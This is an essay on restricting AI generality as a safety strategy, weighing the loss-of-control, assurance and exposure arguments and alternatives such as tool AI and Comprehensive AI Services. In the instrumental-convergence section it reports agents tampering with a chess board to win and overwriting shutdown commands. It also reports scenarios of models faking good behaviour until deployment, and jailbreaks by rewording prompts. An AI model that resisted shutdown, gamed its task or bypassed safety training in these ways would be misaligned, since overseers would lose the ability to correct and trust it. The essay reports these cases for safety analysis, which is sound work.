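# Restricting the generality of AI systems as a safety strategy

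## What does it mean to restrict an AI system's generality?

Generality is the breadth of tasks and subjects that an AI system can handle, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its amino acid sequence, is a standard example. A general-purpose system does a wide range of distinct tasks, or people can adapt it to do them. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are general-purpose because the same model writes code, translates, summarises documents and gives advice on almost any subject.

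Restricting generality means keeping a system narrow on purpose, or narrowing one that is already broad. Supporters expect this to reduce accidents, misuse and, above all, the chance of loss of control, when people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) makes the case in full in *Keep the Future Human*. He wants governments to block AI that is autonomous, general and superhuman all at once, and developers to build controllable tools instead.

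The main objection to restricting generality is that much of current AI's usefulness comes from its breadth, while a narrow system can still cause harm, either by doing its task badly or because the task itself is harmful. Restriction might therefore remove usefulness without removing risk. It is hard to remove one and keep the other because the same ability often brings both. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) observe in *Position: Levels of AGI* that most potentially dangerous skills, including advanced biochemistry, also have legitimate applications.

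### Generality, competence and autonomy

Aguirre distinguishes three properties that discussions of "powerful AI" tend to conflate: generality, autonomy and intelligence. He uses "intelligence" to mean competence, or how well a system does a given cognitive task. Autonomy is how far a system acts without a person approving each step. He draws the three properties as overlapping circles and places artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the middle, where all three are high. He suggests reading the abbreviation as "autonomous general intelligence".

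Some real systems fall in only one of the three circles. AlphaFold is extremely competent at one task but has neither breadth nor autonomy. A robotic lawn mower works all afternoon unsupervised, but it only cuts grass, which takes little skill. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives the small language model as an example of generality alone, since it can attempt almost any question but isn't especially good at answering. A car that drove better than every human would combine autonomy with competence, but it would still fall outside the central overlap because it could only drive.

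In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) give AI systems rough grades from 0 to 5 on autonomy, generality, efficacy (the power to change the surrounding world), and the complexity of the goals a system can pursue.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
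| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The grades are the two authors' judgements, not test results, and the language models in the table are old, but the pattern is still informative. The Waymo car has the most autonomy and the most physical effect of the four systems, yet it scores lower on generality than a chatbot from 2022. Its low generality does not by itself prevent it from hitting someone.

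Aguirre's diagram has no circle for efficacy, which seems to be a gap. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. Even if the two were equally narrow and equally good at picking investments, the second could lose much more money before anyone intervened.

The properties are separable, though not fully independent. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, so a highly capable system can still serve as a tool that a person directs. But they suspect that high autonomy works well only when a system has certain broad abilities, such as recognising when to ask a human for help or modelling what a person has in mind. If so, a restriction that removes those abilities could make an autonomous system less safe.

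### What a developer can restrict

The most obvious thing to restrict is the task. Developers build a chess program, for example, only to play chess. But training a system on one task does not guarantee that it will be narrow, because its breadth depends on how much of the world the task involves. Aguirre points out that developers train language models largely to predict text, which sounds like a single task, and that the models become broad because predicting text well requires so many different abilities.

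Restricting a system's inputs and outputs limits its generality more firmly. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives the example of a classifier that takes colour images of 150 by 150 pixels and distinguishes cats from dogs. Nobody can ask it a chemistry question, because it has no way to receive the question or return an answer.

A developer can also restrict the conditions in which a system operates. Engineers use the term "operational design domain" for the stated places, roads, speeds and weather in which an automated vehicle is designed to work. On the industry's scale of driving automation, a Level 4 car does all the driving under specified conditions, and a Level 5 car does so under all conditions. Similarly, OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat top human players, but only in a version of the game with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

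Developers can also restrict what a system knows, either by leaving chosen material out of the training data (pretraining data filtering) or by training a finished model further to remove knowledge it has learned (unlearning).

The last target, level of abstraction, needs more explanation. It is the distance between a system's outputs and raw data, running from labelling objects, through predicting behaviour, to choosing plans and goals. Take a car approaching a woman who is standing at the kerb:

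1. The camera delivers a grid of pixels. At this level there is no woman, only colour values.
2. A detection program converts part of the grid into "pedestrian at 12 metres".
3. A prediction program takes her recent movement and the direction she is facing, and outputs "she is about to cross".
4. A planning program outputs "brake".
5. A program responsible for the whole trip registers that the street is full of people on foot, and outputs "choose another route".

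A developer can stop at any of these steps and leave the rest to a person or a fixed rule. A system that stops at step 2 cannot decide on a detour, but it can still cause a collision if the detector misses the woman, because every later step relies on the detector's output. Stopping early also leaves work to someone who may be badly placed to do it. At 30 kilometres an hour, the car covers those 12 metres in about 1.4 seconds, which gives a driver very little time to read a warning and react.

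Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a similar hierarchy that covers only plans, with broad goals at the strategic level, intermediate subgoals at the tactical level and specific actions at the operational level. In driving, for example, braking is operational, while changing the route belongs to a higher level.

A system's level of abstraction is different from its breadth. A system can be broad but low-level, like a detector that labels a thousand kinds of object and makes no decisions, or narrow but high-level, like an automatic emergency brake that decides when to act in one situation. In practice, higher-level tasks tend to require broader knowledge. Measuring the distance to a pedestrian takes geometry, but predicting that she will step into the road takes some model of how people behave near traffic. A developer who wants a system to make high-level decisions with very little general knowledge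 probably has conflicting requirements.

### A narrow model and a narrow use of a general model

Suppose two companies sell chess coaching. One builds its product on a conventional chess engine, and the other instructs a general language model to discuss only chess. The language model is still able to write a fraudulent email, and its company relies on the instruction to prevent this, whereas the engine cannot write one whatever anyone types into it. A customer who asks only about chess may see little difference in scope between the two products.

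A system that lacks an ability is different from a general system that its operator has assigned to one job. Aguirre frames the difference in terms of predictability. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but we know it will keep playing chess. He argues that a general-purpose model's particular outputs, the subjects it can deal with, and the kinds of thing it does may all be unpredictable.

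Operators can restrict a general model to one job in several ways. The weakest is probably a written instruction placed before each conversation. Developers can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or run a second program that screens its answers. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) distinguishes what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Instructions and trained refusals act mainly on propensities, so the ability stays in the model, and a user who finds the right wording may bring it out.

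Withholding tools is a stronger restriction. A model with no connection to a bank account cannot make a payment from it, however the request is worded. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that the profile of one underlying model can vary hugely with its environment and tools, so withholding tools does restrict a system. But the restriction applies only to that deployment, and another customer can connect the same model to a bank account. Keep The Future Human also warns that once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), other people can probably remove its built-in safety measures.

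Data filtering and unlearning fall between the two cases because they aim to remove an ability from an otherwise general model. Whether the ability is gone afterwards has to be tested.

Much of the confusion about restriction comes from treating evidence about systems that lack an ability as evidence about systems told not to use it, or the reverse. AlphaFold lacks other abilities, so its record gives little reason to trust a chatbot whose operator has told it to stick to customer service. Similarly, when a user talks a customer-service chatbot into giving legal advice, the instructions have failed, but this doesn't show whether a system without the ability would have been safer. Morris and colleagues rate systems by what they are capable of, regardless of how anyone deploys them. On that view, the chess-coaching language model is still a general system.

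### How researchers have graded generality

Restricting the generality of AI systems in a meaningful way requires being able to tell whether one system is narrower than another. Researchers have proposed several methods for this, but the methods measure different things.

Chollet distinguishes skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. He argues that high skill is weak evidence of breadth, because a developer can produce it with enough training data or hand-written knowledge. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated scope of tasks and allowing for how hard those tasks are to generalise to. He also describes four levels of generalisation. At the lowest, a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possibility does not generalise at all. Local generalisation means handling new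 examples of a known task, broad generalisation means handling unforeseen situations across a whole domain, and extreme generalisation means handling entirely new kinds of task. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation within the range of human experience.

On this account, even human generality is relative. Chollet notes that people are very good at finding short routes through a set of points, but do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb when looking for the longest route. In his view, generality is breadth over a chosen scope and has no absolute scale.

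Chollet's paper also introduced ARC, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test this kind of learning. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Accuracy alone therefore does not capture most of what Chollet set out to measure.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead use a grid of performance and generality. Performance runs from "emerging" to "superhuman", mostly by comparison with skilled adults, and generality is either narrow or general. They classify AlphaFold as "Superhuman Narrow AI" and the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI". They acknowledge that they haven't settled which tasks should count towards generality, what share of them a system must master, or whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory, and they propose no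 benchmark. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split and grade generality from no ability in any domain, through a single speciality, to the full suite of human cognitive tasks.

Morris and colleagues class a Level 5 self-driving car as narrow AI because driving is a single, clearly defined task. But Chollet gives the same kind of car as an example of broad generalisation, because open roads produce situations that no designer foresaw. A rule that allowed only "narrow" systems would therefore permit the car under Morris and colleagues' classification and might forbid it under Chollet's.

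Later work has tried to replace categories with scores. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) draw on the theory behind human intelligence tests to divide cognition into ten equally weighted domains, then add up the scores. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises averaging because it lets strong domains hide weak ones, and proposes measures that reward balance. The choice of formula matters a great deal, because a geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores instead of adding them, would reduce GPT-5's total to zero on account of its memory score.

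Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a profile across ten cognitive faculties instead of a single total. For each faculty, they would compare a system's results with those of a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They concede that good tests are still scarce for several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition. They also recommend testing the whole system, including its tools, and accept that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it.

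In psychology, general intelligence refers to the correlation between abilities, not the number of them, as Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. He measured how much of the variation in language models' scores on four standard tests could be explained by a single shared factor. It explained 92 per cent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64 per cent for models released from September 2024 onwards. The later figure is weak evidence of a trend because it rests on only four models, but it illustrates how a group of models could become more capable in every area and yet less general in the psychologist's sense.

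No single measure of generality is widely accepted, and it is not obvious that one will be. Nobody can list every task, so anyone who builds a measure has to select and weight tasks, partly by judging which ones matter. A further difficulty, noted in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, is that the choice of benchmarks for the DeepMind grid, and any future revision of the grid, remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

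Most of these measures exist to show how close a system has come to human breadth, and one clear failure is enough to show that it falls short. But restricting generality for safety requires evidence that a system cannot do certain things, and a failed test is weak evidence of that. Burnell and colleagues warn that prompt quality can change results dramatically, so a model that fails under one wording may succeed under another. A developer who calls a system narrow therefore has to name the abilities it is supposed to lack and have people try hard to find them.

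## Why might a less general system be safer?

The abilities a developer should leave out depend on what the developer wants to prevent. Supporters of restriction expect a narrow system to lack the means to escape human correction, to be easier to test, and to offer less to criminals and attackers. A system can meet one of these expectations and fail another. For instance, a program that only designs toxic molecules could not resist someone switching it off, but it would be very useful to a poisoner.

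### The loss-of-control argument

The argument that narrow systems cannot escape correction has three premises:

1. Escape takes several different activities. The system would have to detect that people are monitoring it, hide what it is doing, obtain money or computers, and keep operating once people respond.
2. Those activities require a model of people, a model of the system itself, competence in several practical domains, and planning over long periods.
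3. A system of low generality lacks at least one of these.

If the premises are true, a narrow system cannot escape correction even when its objective gives it some reason to.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists seven abilities that seem relevant to escape. Among them are deception, persuasion, theory of mind (inferring what people believe and want), and situational awareness (a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it). Another is self-replication, which shows why breadth might matter. To copy itself to a rented server, a system would have to reach its own weights, pay for the server, pass an identity check and get the copy running on an unfamiliar machine. AlphaFold has no ability that would help with any of these steps.

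The same report notes that experts disagree on which combination of abilities would be enough. This weakens the argument, because if a system could avoid correction just by persuading its operators to leave it running, a fairly narrow system might be able to do so.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews published loss-of-control scenarios. Joe Carlsmith's concerns systems that combine advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness. In Ajeya Cotra's, a model with enough information to recognise its own training behaves well until it is deployed, and later seizes power. The review extracts eight properties from such scenarios, including agency, which it defines as having generality as one component. It then grades 19 experimental studies of whether recent AI systems have these properties. For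 six of the eight, including strategic deception and self-preservation, it rates the evidence "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. It rates situational awareness "weakly implausible" and autonomous replication "speculative".

Those studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, so some of the ratings may already be out of date. For example, Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models regularly identified test prompts as tests. The larger gap for the question of restriction is that the review concerns general-purpose AI and does not compare broad systems with narrow ones. The claim that generality contributes to the danger therefore still rests mostly on reasoning about what escape would involve.

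Researchers met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety work. They judged that a future self-driving car would pose a negligible loss-of-control risk even if it outperformed every human driver, because its generality would be low.

This judgement seems right, provided that the car's software is itself narrow and not a general-purpose model that the manufacturer has assigned to driving. A fault could make the car ignore a command to stop, and someone could die as a result. But the car could not talk a technician out of repairing it or move its software to another computer, and it would eventually run out of charge.

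### A narrow goal does not imply narrow abilities

The theory of instrumental convergence, which holds that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, is a reason to doubt that giving a capable system a modest goal would make it safe. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) recounts Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that efficient goal-directed systems would tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, whatever their main goal was. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later restated the argument and added that a system's intelligence and its final goals are largely independent, so a highly capable system could have a mundane objective and still develop these tendencies. Stuart Russell's version is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead", as quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025).

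The argument also has a mathematical version, which represents an agent's situation as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the states to which those actions lead. Shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself, so an agent that enters it gives up every other option. Suppose an agent could settle permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown. Randomly assigned rewards would make shutdown the best choice only about one time in 100. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a critical reading of this work, sets out the theorem behind that intuition, which is that shutdown gives an agent less power to achieve future goals than the alternatives do, so only a very particular reward function would encourage it.

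The theorem applies only if shutdown is one of the states in the agent's decision problem. A conventional chess engine's states are board positions. None of them represents the computer being switched off, so the engine's calculations don't account for the fact that losing power would stop it from winning. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) similarly notes that an agent that avoids ending a game is harmless, but that the same incentive could lead an agent in the real world to resist shutdown.

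A general model given a narrow goal behaves differently from a chess engine. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes an experiment in which researchers told AI agents to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. The agents occasionally altered the board in their favour, especially when the researchers told them they could not win by normal play. In another experiment, the researchers gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to.

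Winning at chess and solving maths problems are both narrow goals, but the models were able to interfere because they could also edit files and run commands. A chess engine that can only output legal moves could not have done this. The loss-of-control argument therefore supports restricting what a system can do, and gives little support to restricting only what people ask it to do.

The theory of instrumental convergence has critics too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that an agent may have many goals with different weights. Staying on might serve one goal but conflict with others, such as following its operator's instructions, so the agent will not necessarily try to stay on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that trying to avoid shutdown would not be enough to lead to catastrophe, because the agent would also have to regard disempowering humanity as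 necessary for avoiding shutdown.

These criticisms make capable systems with modest goals look less dangerous. They also weaken the case for restriction, because removing the means of escape helps less if general systems are unlikely to use them.

### Narrow training can produce broad abilities

A system of low generality lacks the abilities needed for escape almost by definition. It is harder to establish that a particular system has low generality, and its training objective is a poor guide. GPT-4 was trained to predict text, but Aguirre notes that it developed many capabilities its trainers neither expected nor intended.

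Training a model to predict text gives it broad abilities because text records the results of many different tasks. If the training data includes the moves of a chess game, predicting the next move accurately takes some knowledge of chess. Completing "17 × 24 =" takes arithmetic. Naming the murderer near the end of a detective novel takes some ability to follow the evidence. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, so it favours any internal process that helps, on every subject in the data. Aguirre adds that developers then train these models further on feedback from thousands of people about many kinds of task, which broadens their abilities again.

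The breadth of what a system learns comes largely from its data. A network trained to predict the next item in a sequence, but only on chess moves, would have nothing from which to learn chemistry. A developer who wants a narrow system therefore has to check the data, inputs and outputs as well as the objective. Even a narrow-sounding objective like "make money by trading shares" might lead a system with enough information during training to learn about news, politics and the psychology of other traders, because all of these affect share prices.

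### Losing control without an escape

People can also lose control of something important without any AI system resisting them. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They say this requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to handle disturbances, and subsystems whose goals are compatible with the overall goal. They argue that AI far below superintelligence can disrupt these conditions, and that humans can lose control without the AI gaining it.

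A program that only balances supply and demand on an electricity grid can leave a city without power if it makes a series of bad adjustments faster than the operators can respond. The program has no model of people and no plan, and anyone can switch it off, but by the time someone does, the operators have already lost control of the supply.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that an AI system can have a consequential role without outperforming humans in every domain. Specialised ability may be enough if many organisations deploy the system, give it operational access and come to depend on it. The paper adds that this does not show that moderately capable systems could cause an existential catastrophe, which would require a credible path to a permanent outcome despite safeguards and attempts at recovery.

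Whether the grid example counts against the loss-of-control argument depends partly on the definition of loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A blackout would not normally meet that definition, but it would meet Chin and colleagues' definition because the operators could no longer achieve their goal.

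The loss-of-control argument seems fairly strong for a system that actively resists correction, but it is much weaker for the risk of depending on a system that fails. That risk depends more on three features of the deployment environment that Bengio and colleagues identify: how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An operator can limit all three without making the system narrower.

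### The assurance argument

Assurance means giving people well-founded confidence that a system is safe enough to use. Narrow systems may be easier to assure because, when a task has clear limits, engineers can define correct behaviour, list the conditions in which the system will operate, and test it in those conditions. If real use resembles the tests, the results are a good guide to how the system will behave.

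Nobody can write a complete specification for a general-purpose system, because it has to answer whatever people ask. Bengio and colleagues observe that the diversity of possible uses also makes it very difficult to design tests that anticipate every failure. They cite research in which simply rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense bypassed a model's safety training.

The number of situations to test can grow exponentially. Suppose engineers describe a driving situation with yes/no factors, such as whether it is dark, whether it is raining, and whether a cyclist is nearby. Each new factor doubles the number of combinations, so n factors give 2^n.

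| Yes/no factors | Combinations | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 12 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 34 years |

Allowing the car to drive only in daylight removes one factor and halves the number of cases. Removing ten factors divides that number by 1,024. Engineers usually test only some of the combinations. They may cover every pair of conditions, which takes far fewer tests but can miss a failure that occurs only when, for example, it is dark and raining and a cyclist is present.

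Engineers can bound some narrow tasks much better than others. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, compare a function that reads traffic signs and warns about the speed limit with one that recognises pedestrians for automated driving in a city. Both are narrow, but they consider the sign reader much easier to assure. They expect less uncertainty about what safe behaviour is, how the components will perform, and whether the safety case itself is sound. A road authority publishes its signs in advance, whereas pedestrians vary in posture and clothing, and it is hard to specify how a car should behave around all of them. Still, Burton and McDermid confine their proposals to machine learning for specific tasks in a well-defined context, and they think end-to-end applications and artificial general intelligence raise questions that need significantly more research.

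### How much does a clean test record prove?

Suppose a system passes every test. The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of how high its failure rate could still be. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then

(1 − p)^n

To find a 95 per cent upper bound on p, set this equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

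n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 1 per cent. If the true failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in those trials would have been less than 5 per cent.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. They used the formula C = 1 − R^n, where C is the level of confidence, R is the chance of completing a mile without failure, and n is the number of miles. Their benchmark was the American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death to show that they meet the benchmark. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an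 hour would need around 12.5 years.

That is the most favourable case. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests in which failures occur, a single death would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. They also calculated that the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years, to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent instead of only showing that it is below a ceiling. More common events are much easier to test for. The benchmark for reported injuries was 77 per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

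The formula has no term for generality, so a narrow system needs as many trials as a broad one to support the same claim about its failure rate. Restriction can increase the number of trials needed. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles is for a car that can drive wherever a human can, and they note that testing a more limited kind of automation would require a different human benchmark. If a company kept its cars to roads where human drivers have half the average death rate, it would need 550 million miles to show that the cars were no worse than those drivers.

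### Distribution shift

The statistical advantage of a narrow system is that its tests are more likely to resemble its actual use. The rule of three assumes that the probability of failure, p, is the same in testing and in use. If the system meets situations that differ from those in its tests (distribution shift), p can change and the bound no longer applies.

Suppose a fleet drives Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death, and 1 per cent of those miles are on snow. The upper bound on the death rate for those 2.75 million snowy miles is about 109 per 100 million miles, a hundred times the bound for all miles. If the company then expands to a city where 30 per cent of miles are driven on snow, the original record is compatible with a death rate there of about 33 per 100 million miles, thirty times the bound that the test seemed to establish. A company that kept its cars off snow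 would avoid this problem, provided that the cars could reliably recognise snow and stop driving.

Even if a system stays within its permitted conditions, those conditions can change. Burton and McDermid warn that historical data is an unreliable indicator of future risk because the environment and the system both evolve. A city may redesign its junctions or fill up with electric scooters. After each software update, it is also unclear how much of the old record applies to the new version. And miles may not be independent, since a hundred cars running the same software could all make the same mistake in the same fog.

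The bound fails most completely against an attacker. A chatbot might give a dangerous answer to only one in a million ordinary requests, but an attacker can keep rewording a request until one version works, and then use that version every time.

### Understanding the system as well as testing it

In industries that require extremely low failure rates, regulators do not rely on testing alone. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of commercial aircraft, where critical failures should occur no more than about once in a billion hours. The paper explains that if engineers know nothing else about a system, n hours without a failure justify only about even odds of another n hours without one. Testing one aircraft for a billion hours would take around 115,000 years.

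Aircraft manufacturers can get certification because their engineers understand almost completely how the critical components work. This understanding reduces the amount of testing needed. Bloomfield and Rushby show that if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system contains no relevant faults, n failure-free hours support a prediction of about 10n more. An initial target of 100,000 hours then requires only 10,000 hours of testing, and experience from the first year of operation can help to justify the second.

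A neural network that does one task may be as opaque as one that does many, so narrowness does not automatically make an AI system easier to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby regard near-complete understanding as infeasible for machine learning. They would prefer to trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is easier for some narrow tasks than for others. A guard that enforces a fixed limit on a pump's flow rate needs no AI, but one that keeps a car from hitting other vehicles has to detect them, which usually requires machine learning.

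The assurance argument is strongest for systems with a precise specification, stable conditions and a simple way to catch errors. Many narrow systems lack one or more of these, but a general-purpose system is likely to lack all three.

### The exposure argument

The exposure argument is that a less general system gives people who want to cause harm fewer abilities to misuse. Anyone who controls a system's input, whether as a customer or by hijacking it, can try to use any ability the system has. Most deployments need only a few of those abilities, so the rest can be removed with little loss to legitimate users.

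A bank's customer-service assistant has to explain charges and help people replace lost cards. It doesn't need to be able to write malicious software or plan a laboratory experiment. If the bank uses a general-purpose model, a user may be able to access those abilities with one successful prompt. Someone who takes control of a system that can only choose among approved answers about accounts can get little more than those answers.

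Abilities can also be more dangerous together than separately. Finding a flaw in a company's software and writing a convincing email to one of its employees are each useful to a criminal, but a system that does both can support a more complete attack. Reducing a system's abilities from ten to five cuts the number of possible pairs from 45 to 10. Most pairs are harmless and their number doesn't measure risk, but it may help explain why the uses of a very broad system are hard to foresee.

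An operator can get part of this benefit by withholding tools from a general model, but that does not prevent the model from giving harmful information, such as instructions for making a weapon.

The main objection to the exposure argument comes from Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous*, which accepts that loss of control depends on artificial general intelligence but argues that many other serious risks do not. A malicious expert who wanted to develop a new biological weapon would need only a model with powerful biological capabilities, and damaging cyberattacks at scale don't require general intelligence either. According to the article, the first society-wide dangers will likely come from systems that are superhuman in one hazardous area and mediocre in everything else.

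Reducing the number of abilities a system has makes it safer only if the dangerous ones are removed, and sometimes a dangerous ability is what the system is built to provide. A tool for designing viruses could be extremely narrow and still be among the worst things to release publicly. A broader model without detailed knowledge of biology might be safer in this respect.

Wide use of one system is also a risk because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes, shared models can produce correlated errors across deployments. If thousands of companies build on one general-purpose model, an attack that works against one company may work against many. Specialised systems would probably have different weaknesses if they were truly separate, but a single narrow program used by every hospital would create the same problem.

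## Could specialised systems replace a general agent?

People who want a general AI agent mostly want the work it would do, such as designing an aircraft or running a research programme. Several researchers argue that other kinds of system could do the same work with less risk. Some designs divide the work among narrow systems. Others keep one broad system but remove its power to act, its goals or its knowledge of people. A person or system still has to plan the work, and much of the disagreement is about who or what would do that.

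### Tool AI

Tool AI is AI designed to inform or assist a person who decides, instead of pursuing goals by itself. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the user to accept or ignore. In the passage that a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky explains that a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation and differ in what follows:

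- Both calculate which action A would maximise a quantity P, given a set of data D.
- A tool then displays A, with its likely results and some alternatives.
- An agent then carries out A.

Karnofsky's proposal restricts only execution. It doesn't limit how general the calculation can be, so a tool AI might plan a bus route, a course of chemotherapy or a military campaign. He expected it to be safer because nothing in its instructions gives it a reason to mislead the user. If more data would improve the answer, the tool can recommend collecting it. Developers can let the tool collect some data itself once they have seen that step work in a particular domain.

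Showing someone a plan protects them only if they can judge it. A driver can judge a suggested route because she knows the town, but a chemist has very little to check a sequence of 900 amino acids against when told it treats a disease. A plain-English summary doesn't solve this, because the chemist would still need to know whether the summary is right.

How developers score the advice also matters. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, distinguishes optimising advice for its actual results from optimising it for the results it would have if the client followed it. Suppose treatment X gives a patient ten extra healthy years but only 30 per cent of patients accept it, while treatment Y gives six years and 90 per cent accept it. If developers score a system on what happens to patients, it will recommend Y, which yields an average of 5.4 extra healthy years per patient (0.9 × 6),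 compared with 3 for X (0.3 × 10). More persuasive wording would also raise its score. If they score it only on what each treatment does when a patient takes it, it will recommend X, and persuasion will not affect its score. Drexler accepts that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

The restriction is easy to undo. A few lines of code that run a tool's top-ranked action turn it into an agent, and customers who dislike waiting for a person to act have a reason to add them. Karnofsky replied that anyone who did this to gain power would be ignoring ordinary caution, and that the remedy was security against such people. That may be true, but the safety of a tool AI would then depend on everyone who has a copy. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that people could misuse even a tool that developers had isolated.

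### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler's main proposal, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), divides work among services that each perform a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service translates documents, for example, and another could check bridge designs. Some services coordinate others. Together, the services could eventually perform every task people want done, at a superhuman level, and Drexler says the "C" in CAIS is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI.

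CAIS restricts the purpose of each system and how long it pursues any goal, and it gives no single agent a broad goal such as curing cancer or making a company rich. It does not restrict how general the collection of systems is as a whole.

A fixed set of services could not handle tasks nobody had anticipated, so Drexler includes the service of developing new services. Suppose a city wants a program to predict which of its water pipes will burst. One service turns the request into a specification and asks the city's engineers about anything ambiguous. Others propose designs, train the program and test it. Another monitors the finished program and collects complaints for the next version. The finished program predicts burst pipes and contains none of the services that built it.

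Drexler uses the same idea to answer a classic fear, that an AI able to improve itself would rapidly become superintelligent. He accepts that progress could become extremely fast, because AI research consists of tasks that people do, and if AI can automate human tasks in general, it can automate AI research. But one service can search for better training algorithms while another designs chips, and neither has to modify itself or be good at everything. In this model, the development process might produce agents, but it doesn't need them to run.

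CAIS does not restrict knowledge either. Drexler's favourite example is translation, which improves when the system has more knowledge of physics, law and psychology. However much knowledge it has, the system takes in text, returns a translation and stops. This answers some parts of the loss-of-control argument better than others. A very good translation system probably has a detailed model of people, which is one of the things escape would require. Its safety depends on having no long-term task and no way to do anything except return a translation.

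Dividing an AI system into services would let engineers test each service separately, freeze the version that passed, and limit its memory, computing power and information. They could also have independent services check each other's proposals for flaws. Drexler thinks such control would be harder with a single agent that develops its own abilities without engineers observing the process.

He doesn't claim the result would be safe by construction, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents. The same services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he thinks somebody probably will unless others actively prevent it. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He hopes strong security services would exist by then, which seems to require that fairly responsible organisations get there first.

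### Making specialists from a stronger system

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, had earlier considered a worse starting point. Suppose developers already have an opaque AI that can build better AIs, and competition guarantees that somebody will use it. He suggested using it to produce specialists, as follows:

1. The developers have the strong system build the smallest system that can still learn a wide range of subjects.
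2. They teach separate copies of this small learner, each from audited material on one speciality.
3. They shrink each specialist again, to strip out whatever its speciality doesn't need. This can include the ability to learn anything more.
4. They start every new job from the same saved state, so that a specialist cannot accumulate information from one job to the next.

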